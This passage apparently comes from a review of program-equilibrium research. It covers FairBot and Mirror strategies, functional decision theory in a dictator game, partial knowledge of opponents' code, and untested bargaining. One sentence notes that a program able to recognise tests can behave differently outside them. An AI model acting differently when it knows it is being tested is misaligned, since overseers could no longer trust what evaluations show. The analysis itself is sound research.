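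When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other would, so their documents allow both to share or both to take everything. The judge also has to choose between these outcomes. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because it searches for a proof that the other program cooperates. Mirror's document describes no such search, and the judge chose sharing because it interpreted the strategy as cooperative in spirit, like tit-for-tat. A less charitable judge could apply the same document and have both Mirrors take everything.

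### What functional decision theory adds

For any single decision in this game, taking increases the dictator's own utility by 0.68 if everything else stays fixed, so a causal agent that cared only about itself would always take. Sharing increases the two players' total utility by 2.76, so a causal agent that cared only about total welfare would always share. These two strategies finished last. Glass concludes that the game rewards functional decision theory, because a player who would take where Mirror shares would have a different document, and other players would treat it differently.

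As with submitted programs, however, a causal agent could also submit Mirror if it chose its document before the others read it.

The paper also uses functional decision theory in a more distinctive way, to choose which document to submit. Authors who care only about total welfare face the same problem with the same information, so they will probably reach the same conclusion. One of them who follows functional decision theory therefore asks what all such authors should submit. To answer this, Glass assigned the whole group one strategy, let the authors outside it adapt, and calculated total welfare.

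Cooperation coalition came first for every group size from 5% to 50% of the population, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level with it. Generous came eighth out of nine, because it attracts strategies that exploit it and does nothing to discourage them. Altruistic authors who chose individually, taking everyone else's choice as given, also settled on conditional strategies, so the two ways of choosing a document lead to much the same advice in this game.

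### When programs know only part of each other's code

So far, every player could see the other's full program or strategy, or at least run it. Duclaux and colleagues developed a model that allows for partial information. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program the opponent has submitted. These can range from identifying the opponent exactly to being the same whoever the opponent is.

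DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limited proof search, has been adapted to cases where a program is uncertain which opponent it faces. For each possible opponent, the adapted program looks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents with such a proof reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60%, for example, it cooperates when it is 70% sure of facing a provable cooperator. If the opponent is actually a defector, the program gets nothing, so unlike DupocBot it can end up below the disagreement outcome.

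Partial knowledge of an opponent's program does not help if the opponent can always swap in a program that looks the same but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when every player can do this, the only outcomes of equilibria without random choices are those of the original game, which means mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing a program on a few inputs has this weakness if the program can recognise the tests and behave differently outside them.

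A simple calculation shows how much knowledge is enough in one case. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 3. If a player switches to a program that defects, the other side notices with probability *r* and defects too, and otherwise still cooperates. Switching earns

3(1 − *r*) + *r* = 3 − 2*r*,

which is more than 2 if *r* is below 50%. Cooperation can therefore survive even if half of all such switches go unnoticed.

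In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that giving programs more information about each other increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread through a population. They have not proved that this always holds, because more information also changes how the existing programs behave. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs know.

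### Deals with little to argue about

These studies provide much better evidence that agents can reach a deal than that they can agree on its terms. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious deal. In the dictator game, the rules fix a share at half, so no agent can ask for 60%.

The repeated games did allow unequal deals. In the 2014 tournament, a program could have insisted on defecting in ten of the 100 rounds while its opponent always cooperated. It would have scored 320 and its opponent 270, both more than the 100 points each would have scored from mutual defection. As far as the entries' descriptions show, nobody submitted such a program. TatForTit did win a larger share by defecting late, but it relied on surprise rather than agreement.

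Glass suggests letting dictators choose how much to share, mainly so that they could punish small offences lightly. This would also introduce a bargaining problem. Two Mirrors could consistently give each other any amount, and a strategy that shared only with fair players would need a definition of fair. The experiment on surrogate goals did not test bargaining over shares either, because its threats were fixed.

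A direct test could use the $10 from the Ultimatum Game. Language models would write programs for owners with different fair points, such as $5 and $7, and the programs would read each other before making their demands. The experimenters could measure how often the programs failed to agree, how much money they lost, and whether stubborn programs did better than flexible ones. None of the tournaments described here measured these things.
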